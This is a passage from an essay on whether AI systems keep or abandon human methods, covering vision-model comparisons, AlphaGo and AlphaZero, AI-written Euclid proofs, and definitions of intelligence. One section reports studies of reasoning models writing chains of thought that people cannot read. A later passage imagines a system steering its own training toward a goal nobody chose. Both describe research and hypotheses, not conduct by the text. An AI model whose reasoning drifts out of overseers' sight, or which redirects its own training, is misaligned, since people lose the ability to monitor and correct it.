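These studies probably disagree partly because they use different measures. Athreya and Malladi gave the same 45 models three other tasks, including picking the odd one out of three colours and out of three objects. A model's rank on one task was a weak guide to its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62, so a result on one of these tasks doesn't show how human-like a model's vision is in general.

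Resemblance also depends on how difficult the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ordered distorted photographs by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. Models generally beat people on clear photographs, but mistakes there are so few that comparing them reveals little. On harder photographs, no type of model they tested was as consistent with people as people were with one another. Which of the two main vision network designs was more human-like changed between moderate and severe distortion, so researchers who each tested only one level could have reached opposite conclusions.

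A model can also score high on brain similarity without representing things the way the brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision models get nearly the same scores, and that with fitted weights the best ones predict a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain does. At that level, a higher score could not show that a model had become more human-like. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) describes cases in which a trained network and one with random weights predicted brain activity about equally well but captured different parts of it. Models might therefore become more or less human-like even while their brain-similarity scores stay level.

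Scores also depend on how much brain data researchers have for fitting the weights. Gokce and colleagues found that adding recordings raised brain similarity steadily and had a larger effect than any change to the networks. A low score is therefore not a direct measure of how different a network is from a brain, although the amount of data doesn't explain why one network scores lower than another on the same recordings.

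### Human-level accuracy and training

If passing human performance were the main cause of divergence, resemblance should start to fall at about the human level. The evidence rarely shows this. On Brain-Score, the decline began at 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when networks were still well short of people. In the silhouette task, resemblance did not decline on average above human accuracy. Reading times are the best case for this explanation because information that readers lack directly changes a model's predictions, but nobody has shown that the turning point there is at the human level.

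Training explains more of the results. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, got 75% of the silhouettes right and had an error consistency of 0.45. ViT-B/16, a network trained to sort photographs into labelled categories, got 76% right but had an error consistency of only 0.22. Their accuracy is almost the same, so it can't account for the difference. The networks also learned from different pictures, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the training goal.

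The network whose importance maps best matched people's in the ClickMe comparison also had unusual training, which included pictures with small changes designed to fool it. Such training forces a network to ignore details that people wouldn't notice. The peak in that comparison may therefore have more to do with this training than with the network's accuracy.

To test the effect of training directly, Linsley and colleagues trained networks to recognize objects while making their importance maps as close as possible to those from the ClickMe game, a method they call harmonization. The networks' decisions became more like people's, and so did their sensitivity to changes designed to fool them. The networks also matched neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex significantly better. This improvement is the most convincing part of the result because the training used the regions people had marked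 but no recordings from neurons. The earlier mismatch was therefore avoidable with this kind of network.

Training on brain data has a smaller effect. When Gokce and colleagues trained a vision network on brain recordings as well as labelled photographs, its average brain similarity rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The same trade-off appeared in the four other networks they tried. In Merlin and Toneva's language models, by contrast, training on brain scans improved language skills. Making a system more human-like may lower its performance, but this seems to depend on the task and the method, and so far the loss has been small.

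Developers could therefore probably keep some kinds of resemblance as systems improve, but they have little commercial reason to when a less human-like method gets the same or better answers. Most of the systems in these comparisons also learned mainly from photographs people had labelled or text people had written. The studies of brain activity and reading times included hardly any systems that had learned much from results.

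## How methods change when systems learn from results rather than human examples

Learning from results, unlike pretraining, does not reward a system for imitating people, so it is the stage of training most likely to make AI systems abandon human methods. The best evidence comes from board games and, since 2026, from mathematics.

### What the reward strengthens

When a system learns from results, a program scores each attempt, usually by checking only how it ended. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the system tries again.

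In symbols, pretraining adjusts the network's numbers, $\theta$, to maximize

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where each $w_t$ is a word that somebody wrote. Learning from results maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole attempt that the system produces itself and $R(\tau)$ is its score. Every term of the first formula contains a human word, and the second formula contains none.

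A score that gives no credit for human methods doesn't penalize them either. Suppose a model knows two ways to attack a certain type of problem. It uses the usual human method in 90% of its attempts and succeeds half the time. It uses an unfamiliar method in the other 10% and succeeds 80% of the time. If each round of training sets the proportions of the two methods to their proportions among the successes, the unfamiliar method spreads like this:

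| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the unfamiliar method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 92% |

If the two methods succeeded equally often, the unfamiliar one would stay at about 10%. If the model never tried it, training could not strengthen it. Learning from results therefore moves a system away from human methods only when it sometimes tries another method and that method works better.

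Pretraining makes a system less likely to depart from human methods, because it makes those methods much more probable from the start. Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its pretrained version, and some score its intermediate steps against human solutions, which rewards it for following human methods. We expect the largest departures where a system learns from scratch, each attempt takes little time or compute, and people haven't already found the best method.

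### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

All three conditions hold in the board game Go. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. AlphaGo then played against versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

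AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol completely surprised Lee and the commentators (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen that move about one time in 10,000. A system that starts from human games can therefore learn to play moves that humans rarely would, provided it also looks ahead and learns from who wins.

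AlphaGo Zero, its successor, trained without human games. It began by placing stones at random and learned only from the rules and the result of each game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind's 2017 paper on the program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also describes a network of the same design that learned from human games. That network was better at predicting what people would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Since the design was the same, this is unusually direct evidence that the two kinds of training produce different play, and that the less human-like play was stronger here.

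AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go, including many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, although it later preferred others. It learned some things in a strange order. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

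DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and called the result AlphaZero. According to Schut and colleagues, earlier researchers had found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. This is some support for the convergence argument, because AlphaZero arrived at many of the ideas people use, though it combined them in its own way.

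### Chess concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero had chess knowledge that people didn't, and whether people could learn it. They point out that a machine can be superhuman because it calculates more, reasons in a new way with familiar knowledge, or knows something new. Earlier chess engines such as Deep Blue owed their strength mostly to calculation. Their study examined the other two possibilities.

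They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal representation. A position contains more of the concept the further its representation lies in that direction. To find these directions, they took positions where AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play over another, and looked for a set of weights that ranked positions along the chosen line above those along the rejected one. Of the sets that did this, they used the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which forces most of the weights to zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

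The researchers then kept only the concepts that passed two filters. First, a concept had to contain information found in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human games. (The human games covered a wider variety of positions, so a lack of variety in them doesn't explain the difference.) Second, the concept had to be teachable, which they tested on another AI system with no prior knowledge of it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

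Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then tried more puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero lacks the habits people form when they learn which ideas are supposed to matter in which positions.

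At least some of what AlphaZero learned without people is therefore within people's reach, but the study doesn't show how much. The filter for teachability removed concepts that another machine could not learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they were most likely to find too hard. The method would also miss any concept that isn't a straight direction in the representation. The study had only four players and compared them only with their own earlier results, so any improvement could have come from getting used to the style of the puzzles rather than learning the concepts. The grandmasters could also study AlphaZero's solutions, and understanding a good plan is much easier than finding one.

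### Silver and Sutton's forecast

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of learning from reward, expect the rest of AI to follow the same course. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Imitation also can't produce a discovery that no person has made. They forecast that agents will learn mainly from their own experience over long periods, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

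Silver and Sutton also expect agents to stop reasoning in human terms. A system that learned to copy human thought a thousand years ago might have explained a physical event theologically, and one that did so three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People improved on these explanations by making predictions and checking them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an agent has to do the same. They also think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought.

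One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated around 100 million of its own by trial and error. People had also designed the language it used, so AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. Current language models also learn first from human text and then from results, on a larger scale, so experience has so far added to human data without replacing it.

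The forecast is most plausible where a computer can score an attempt in seconds. A new drug may take years to show its effects, so an agent that learns from millions of attempts would need a good simulation to learn about drugs by trial and error. Human knowledge should remain useful for longer in such fields, because it summarizes experience that would be slow and expensive to repeat.

### Drift in written reasoning

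Language models that learn from results usually write out their reasoning before they answer. At first this text resembles human reasoning, because the model was trained on so much of it. But if the reward depends only on the answer, training will keep whatever text helps produce correct answers, whether or not people can read it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported an early case in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier to follow but the results slightly worse, which is what we would expect if writing the way humans do slightly limited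 the model's reasoning.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI later that year and found that OpenAI's o3 model used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) covers 14 models, most of which sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow and then gave a clear answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The reasoning was harder to read on harder questions.

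Jose also tested whether the unreadable text was useful. When models had to work from only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed. Some of the unreadable text may just be a by-product that nothing in training discouraged.

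These findings show that the form of a system's reasoning moves away from human writing when nothing in the reward encourages it to stay close. The method may still be human, just as a mathematician's rough notes can be meaningless to anyone else and still record an ordinary calculation. To find out whether the method has changed too, researchers have to look at the solutions themselves, and mathematics is a good place to do that.

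### Euclid's propositions proved again

Euclid's *Elements* builds up geometry and the theory of numbers from 5 postulates, 5 common notions and 132 definitions. It contains 465 propositions, and the proof of each may use only what comes before it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 again. Claude Opus 4.6 did it three times, and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, but not Euclid's proof.

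Li and colleagues compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. For two proofs that cite the sets of items $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the number of items that both proofs cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. The overlap averaged about 0.68 between different runs of Opus, and about 0.37 between Opus and Heath.

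The models relied much more on first principles. In Heath's text, 87% of citations are to earlier theorems, compared with about 60% in the Opus proofs. The rest are to definitions, postulates and common notions. For example, Euclid uses three earlier theorems to prove by contradiction that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. The AI proof checks directly that the new ratios meet the definition of equal ratios, so the two proofs have no citation in common.

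Li and colleagues suggest that mathematicians prove theorems partly to save themselves effort later, whereas the models treated every item on the list alike. This is close to Griffiths's account of human intelligence. Saved results are less useful to a system that can easily redo the work.

An AI judge then sorted the proofs by how they differed from Heath's. These are the counts after Opus had corrected its 26 faulty proofs:

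| Model | Same citations | Same route, more or less detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (average of three runs) | 21 | 317 | 126 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 |

Opus was more likely to take a different route on harder propositions. The share of different routes rose from 10% where the human proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern, but Fable 5.1 took too few different routes to show a reliable one. Some of this increase is to be expected, because a long proof offers more points at which to diverge, and two human mathematicians would presumably also differ more on long proofs than on short ones.

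Greater capability was not enough on its own to produce less human methods. The judge detected no errors in either of the two newer models, yet Fable 5.1 took a different route from Heath on only 7% of the propositions, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 35%. Opus, the oldest and least accurate model, was in between. Something else about how the companies build and train their models must have a large effect, but the study doesn't identify it.

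### What the citation counts leave open

The figures of 0.68 and 0.37 are less striking than they look. All the runs behind the 0.68 come from a single model, Opus, so it mostly measures how consistent Opus is with itself. Different models generally overlapped more with each other than with Heath, which is better evidence for a shared AI style. But nobody compared Heath with other human authors. If two geometers working independently overlapped by only 0.4, an overlap of 0.37 would not be unusual.

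The instructions also made the citations differ, because the models had to list every item they used, while Euclid and Heath often leave obvious steps unstated and never cite many of the definitions. Opus cited about 7.7 items per proposition and Heath about 4.1. If Opus had cited everything Heath did and added only what he left out, the overlap on a proposition with these average numbers would be 4.1 / 7.7, or 0.53. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cited more than ten items per proposition, so their overlap could hardly exceed 0.4 even if they argued exactly as Euclid did.

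The same difference in how citations are recorded also makes the models seem to rely on first principles more than they do. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by repeating the analysis with theorems only, and the models still cite earlier and more distant theorems than Heath does. They also told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems, but this barely changed its overlap with Heath. The models' tendency to go back to earlier results is therefore probably real, although Heath may have left some routine early theorems unstated too.

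The counts of different routes are better evidence of a difference in method, because the judge was supposed to ignore extra detail and decide whether two proofs passed through the same main intermediate conclusions. Two of the researchers checked 18 of the 371 Opus proofs that the judge had classed as taking a different route. They agreed with all 18 classifications but found four borderline. Nobody made the same check for the other two models.

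Memorization may also affect the results, because the *Elements* is one of the most widely reproduced books in history and Heath's proofs were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data. Fable 5.1 might be closer to Heath because it reasons more like Euclid, or just because it has memorized Heath's proofs better.

The study also can't show how much of the difference comes from learning from results, because all three models learned first from human text and then from results. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the same propositions to one model at several stages of its training. If reward leads the model away from human methods, the number of different routes should rise after pretraining, even on propositions it could already prove.

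### Gowers on wide search

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that language models can now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for the work. He calls this swallowing the "bitter lesson", Sutton's name for the observation that general methods with a lot of computation tend to beat methods built on human insight. The models still learned from an enormous number of human proofs, but they didn't need anyone to explain how mathematicians find them.

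A month earlier, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) tried to describe how the models find proofs. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. Gowers noticed that nearly all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. He doubted that the models had a special talent for these, because finding a proof also involves looking for things that might exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an argument by induction work.

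He thought the more likely explanation was how the models search. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can make many failed attempts. That suits some ways of finding an example, such as trying all the standard ones or picking one at random. Other ways require a sense of whether one is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". A mathematician may start with a rough guess, work out why it fails, and use the failure to make a better guess. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often replied that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

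Such a sense matters because it greatly reduces the number of sequences to search. If there are ten possible moves at each step, there are a trillion possible sequences of 12 steps. A mathematician who can dismiss eight of the ten moves at every step has only 4,096 to consider. A machine that works a million times faster than the mathematician, but dismisses nothing, can search only six steps deeper than it could at human speed. Speed therefore makes up for poor judgement much less well in long proofs than in short ones.

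Other accounts from 2026 describe a similar style. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A comment on that result, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AIs are "One of Us"* (2026), attributes the most surprising AI results to persisting with approaches that people might have dismissed as not worth their time. Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature.

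Wide search can still find new approaches. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof that impressed the mathematician Terence Tao. Everyone who had worked on the problem had started with roughly the same sequence of moves. The model instead used a human formula, well known in related areas, that nobody had thought to try on this kind of question. The number theorist Arul Shankar went further, saying in a remark published by OpenAI and reported by Physics World that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

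### Whether reward can teach a system what to drop

Gowers gives two reasons why models might not develop a sense of which directions are promising. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so a model can't learn from them which directions failed. And a system that can run a huge search gains little from narrowing it. He expects models to overcome the problem, probably quite soon, but thinks they may need something other than more of the same training.

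AlphaZero is a reason to think that reward can teach a system which options are worth considering. It beat the chess engine Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. Its network had learned which moves to consider only from the results of its own games. But AlphaZero had to choose each move within a limited search, so training favoured networks that searched efficiently. A language model that may make thousands of attempts at a theorem, with full reward if one succeeds, is under much less pressure to search efficiently. Chess also gives a clear result after every game, whereas a failed attempt at an open problem may have been one step from success.

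A system can also drop bad ideas by testing them. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude didn't solve it, but the attempt produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes this result as the first major advance by AI on the distribution of primes, although it brought the hypothesis no closer to a proof.

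Anthropic's record of the session describes a coordinator that did almost no mathematics itself and sent written instructions to other agents for 54 hours. The instructions usually included a forecast of what an agent would find. They also required the agent to try its argument on a mathematical object for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument seemed to work there too, it had to be wrong. Human mathematicians use the same kind of check. It catches many bad ideas, but only once they are developed enough to test. Good intuition would avoid most of them earlier.

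### Later results in mathematics

In August, Gowers observed that the strongest theorems the models had proved were mostly not at the level of their strongest counterexamples. That was out of date by October 6, when OpenAI announced several hundred results, including a major theorem, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences.

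His explanation in terms of search did better. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but the model found hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". We might expect such a synthesis from a system that has wide knowledge and can keep trying combinations. However, the finished proof doesn't show how many other combinations the model tried, so we can't tell from it whether the model was good at choosing which ones to try or searched through a very large number.

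Gowers had said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. That problem concerns how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The solution used a method completely unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians quickly adopted it. The quasi-Riemann proof also surprised people, and number theorists have been working out what they can do with it. Its lack of new concepts doesn't clearly disqualify it, because the cap-set proof was only a few pages long and applied fairly standard algebra in an unexpected way. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is even harder to judge by this standard, because experts could not make sense of the outline that came with it.

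Some philosophers of mathematics would instead test whether a system can introduce a new kind of object. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that current models recombine existing ideas and search among the results. A program that searches for a better set or sequence can find only sets and sequences. Évariste Galois introduced a new kind of object, the group, to explain why some equations of the fifth degree have solutions in terms of roots and others don't, and no list of examples would have led to it. If models only recombine, Gangloff argues, making them faster will never lead them to such ideas. He admits that this premise is a conjecture based on their record so far.

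The quasi-Riemann proof fits Gangloff's description of the models, but it makes the limit look less important, because mathematicians had wrongly believed that this problem was beyond that limit. People may sometimes invent a new concept because they can't hold enough of the old ones in mind to see how they connect. If so, a machine with a larger memory would need fewer new concepts than we do, and its proofs would look unoriginal for a reason that has little to do with ability.

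Gowers proposes an experiment in which a model would gain marks during training for reaching a solution, but lose them for exploring too many dead ends or taking its answer from the literature. He thinks this might lead it to do research in a more human way and to solve problems it can't solve now. The penalty would act like the computation term in Griffiths's formula, giving the machine a reason to limit its search, as humans have. If the experiment worked, developers could make a system's methods more human without giving it human examples, by changing how they score its attempts.

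## What it would mean to redefine intelligence

Gowers's penalty for dead ends would be a human decision about what counts as doing mathematics well. According to the redefinition claim, systems beyond human level could make decisions of this kind themselves and so change what counts as intelligence. That could mean any of four things:

1. A system starts using the word "intelligence" for something else (relabelling).
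2. It keeps the familiar abilities but gives them different weights (reweighting).
3. It finds abilities for which people have no concept (discovery).
4. It changes what its own improvement aims at (redirection).

A language model can easily give "intelligence" a new definition, such as the ability to compress data. If enough people read text that uses the word this way, they may start using it this way too. Turing expected usage to change, though he thought people would change it. A new meaning doesn't alter what anyone can do, so the only reason to adopt it is that it is clearer or more convenient.

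Any system that can write down a formula can change how much each ability counts toward intelligence. Whether other people should accept its weights depends on why they want a ranking. A hospital that needs a diagnostic system and a shipping company that needs a route planner will weight abilities differently, and neither is wrong. A system could still give everyone a reason to prefer its weights by showing that they predict success at new tasks better than the usual weights do. Without such evidence, ranking first under its own weights means little, because it may have chosen weights that favor it.

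Discovery is harder, but people would have better reasons to accept the result. In the 1790s, Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly around obstacles, and the surgeon Louis Jurine found that they flew into things when he plugged their ears. Nobody could explain this until Donald Griffin and George Pierce detected the bats' ultrasonic cries in 1938. People therefore had good evidence of echolocation more than 140 years before they had a concept of it. They tested the bats' ability without sharing it, and they could test a machine's unfamiliar abilities in the same way. If an ability had no observable effect, people could not tell whether the machine had it.

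Redirection doesn't require anyone's agreement. A system that controls its own training could start keeping the changes that raise some new score, and its successors would improve by that standard whatever anyone else called intelligence. People might have to live with the consequences, but they would have no reason to adopt the standard just because a very capable system had, since being good at reaching a goal doesn't show that the goal is a good one.

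### When new weights change the ranking

Suppose two environments are all that matter, and three agents have these scores:

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

A beats B under the first set of weights, and B beats A under the second. If $w$ is the weight of the first environment, A is ahead when

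$$0.9w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.5w + 0.6(1-w)$$

which is true when $w$ is more than 3/7, or about 43%. C does better than both of the others in each environment, so C comes first under any weights.

Reweighting can therefore change the order of two systems only if each is better than the other at something. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no weights can put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 and a person are more like A and B. GPT-5 knows far more, but the person can remember yesterday, so which one ranks higher depends on how much weight knowledge and memory get. The less a system's profile resembles a human's, the more its ranking against people can depend on the weights.

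Discovering a new environment could undo even C's lead, which was certain only as long as nobody could add to the list of environments. Suppose somebody adds a third environment, in which A scores 1 and C scores 0. If all three environments have the same weight, A now averages 0.73 and C 0.53.

### The Legg-Hutter score on different machines

Legg and Hutter's formula seems to leave no room for either change, because it already includes every computable environment and weights each one by the length of its shortest description. But that length depends on the reference machine that reads the description. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of machine matters in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

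Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines lengthens a description by no more than the length of that program. The extra length hardly matters when the description is millions of bits long, but each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a translation program of 1,000 bits could change a weight by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$.

For example, suppose an agent always presses the same button, and one environment gives it the full reward as long as it continues, but nothing more once it presses another. A reference machine can be built on which the one-bit program "0" produces this environment, and every other program has to begin with a "1" and nine zeros. This environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/1,024. The button-presser scores at least 0.5 and no agent can score more than about 0.501,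 so it has at least 99.8% of the highest possible intelligence.

Leike and Hutter prove that for every agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to get the highest possible score on a given reference machine. But with an unlucky choice of that machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights.

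They also prove that when all computable environments count, no agent can win under every choice of weights. If C ever acts differently from A, some environment rewards what A does and punishes what C does. C was certain to win under any weights because the list of environments was short.

We need a separate standard to reject the machine with a special code for button-pressing as rigged and choose a simple one instead, because the formula defines simplicity relative to the reference machine. So far that standard is human judgement about which machines look natural. If a superhuman system preferred another machine, we couldn't use the formula to show that it was wrong.

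### Discovery or a change of subject

Some new definitions are clearly better than the old ones. People used to judge temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. A metal railing in winter feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the skin faster. Early thermometers were more consistent, but mercury and alcohol ones gave different readings between their fixed points because the two liquids expand differently. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance, and physicists went on to connect temperature with the motion of molecules.

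The physicists' definition still described what people had felt with their hands. It agreed with touch in clear cases, such as fire and ice, and it explained why touch was wrong about the railing. Physicists could now correct different kinds of thermometer to agree with one another, and the new quantity appeared in simple laws that predicted things nobody had yet measured.

A useful new definition can also make a word refer to something different. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the quantity of heat. A warm bath gives off far more heat as it cools than a cup of boiling water does. If Black had redefined "temperature" as the quantity of heat, the word would still have named something real, but the bath would have become "hotter" than the cup, and people would have needed another word to say which one would scald them.

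We can judge a new definition of intelligence in the same way. It should match our judgment in clear cases, such as comparing a person with a mouse, and explain our mistakes in other cases. For example, it might explain why an IQ score is more informative about a person than about a language model. Different ways of measuring intelligence under the definition should give similar results, and those results should predict how well a system will do at tasks it has never tried. The rigged reference machine fails at once because it makes the button-presser nearly as intelligent as anything can be, without giving us any reason to believe that.

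Intelligence may not be like temperature. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no single scale, the best new definition might replace intelligence with several quantities, much as Black needed two quantities where people had used one. Physicists could also follow Thomson's reasoning, but a superhuman system's reasons for its definition might be too long or strange for any person to follow. People could then test the system's predictions but not fully judge whether its definition still described intelligence.

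### What grows in an intelligence explosion

The choice of definition also affects Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for human-level systems, "AI+" for anything more intelligent, and "AI++" for a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless something prevents it. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the premise that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

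If each generation makes the next one 10% more intelligent, intelligence increases more than tenfold in 25 generations. But if the first gain is 10%, the next is 5%, and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. We can't tell from Good's argument or from a definition of intelligence which of these is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers avoids this by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires only a capacity, *G*, such that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. The ability to design AI is an obvious candidate. If *G* correlates with other abilities people care about, those will grow too.

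This version depends on how *G* is linked to other abilities, not on what *G* is called, because *G* would grow under any name. A series of systems might get much better at designing AI while their judgement about people hardly improved. The general factors in benchmark scores are weak evidence against this, because they come from models whose developers were trying to improve many abilities at once. A system working only on its ability to design AI might not produce the same pattern.

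Hutter (2012), replying to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of simulated people and their whole world ran a thousand times faster than ours, they would notice nothing, because their clocks and conversations would speed up with them. To an outside observer, they would do a thousand years' work in one year. They would be more intelligent if intelligence were defined as the number of problems solved per year of our time, but not if it were defined as how well they think.

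Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. On the Legg-Hutter scale it does, because the weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment. An agent that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 gains very little on this scale, but it misses only a tenth as much reward as before, which is a large improvement for anyone who cares about its failures. Intelligence could therefore level off on one scale and keep growing on another, even though the system's behaviour was the same.

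### Adaptability in place of general intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv propose giving up general intelligence as the goal of AI. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and that we overlook the many tasks we're bad at.

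The four researchers would aim instead for a system that can learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and can also learn useful things that people can't do. They care more about how quickly a system can learn a new skill than about how many it already has. Such a system might specialise heavily, as long as it could adapt when the task changed.

This is reweighting supported by an argument, and it does quite well by the standard of temperature. It agrees with the usual view that a person is more intelligent than a chess engine, and it explains why the engine's skill was misleading. It is close to Chollet's definition, and both still depend on people to decide which tasks are important.

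Measuring intelligence by adaptability also requires choosing how to weight different abilities. Suppose one system learns a task in an hour from a million examples, and another learns it in a week from ten. The first would be better for sorting parcels, where examples are plentiful, and the second for diagnosing a disease that only ten people have ever had. Both are adaptable, but which is more intelligent depends on how much we value learning quickly compared with learning from few examples.

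### How people change the standard

People have been redefining intelligence in response to machines for decades. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. Once a machine can do something, people tend to decide that doing it never took intelligence.

This is sometimes fair. Hofstadter himself guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could not hold a conversation. People who had seen chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines then had a good reason to change their minds, because they had been wrong about what it takes to play well. It would be an excuse if they dismissed every achievement this way, regardless of what they learned about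 how the machine did it.

When people have named a test in advance, it is easier to tell a reason for redefining intelligence from an excuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that a proof of the hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection nobody had made. In October, five weeks before the proof, he said that it needed something beyond current AI.

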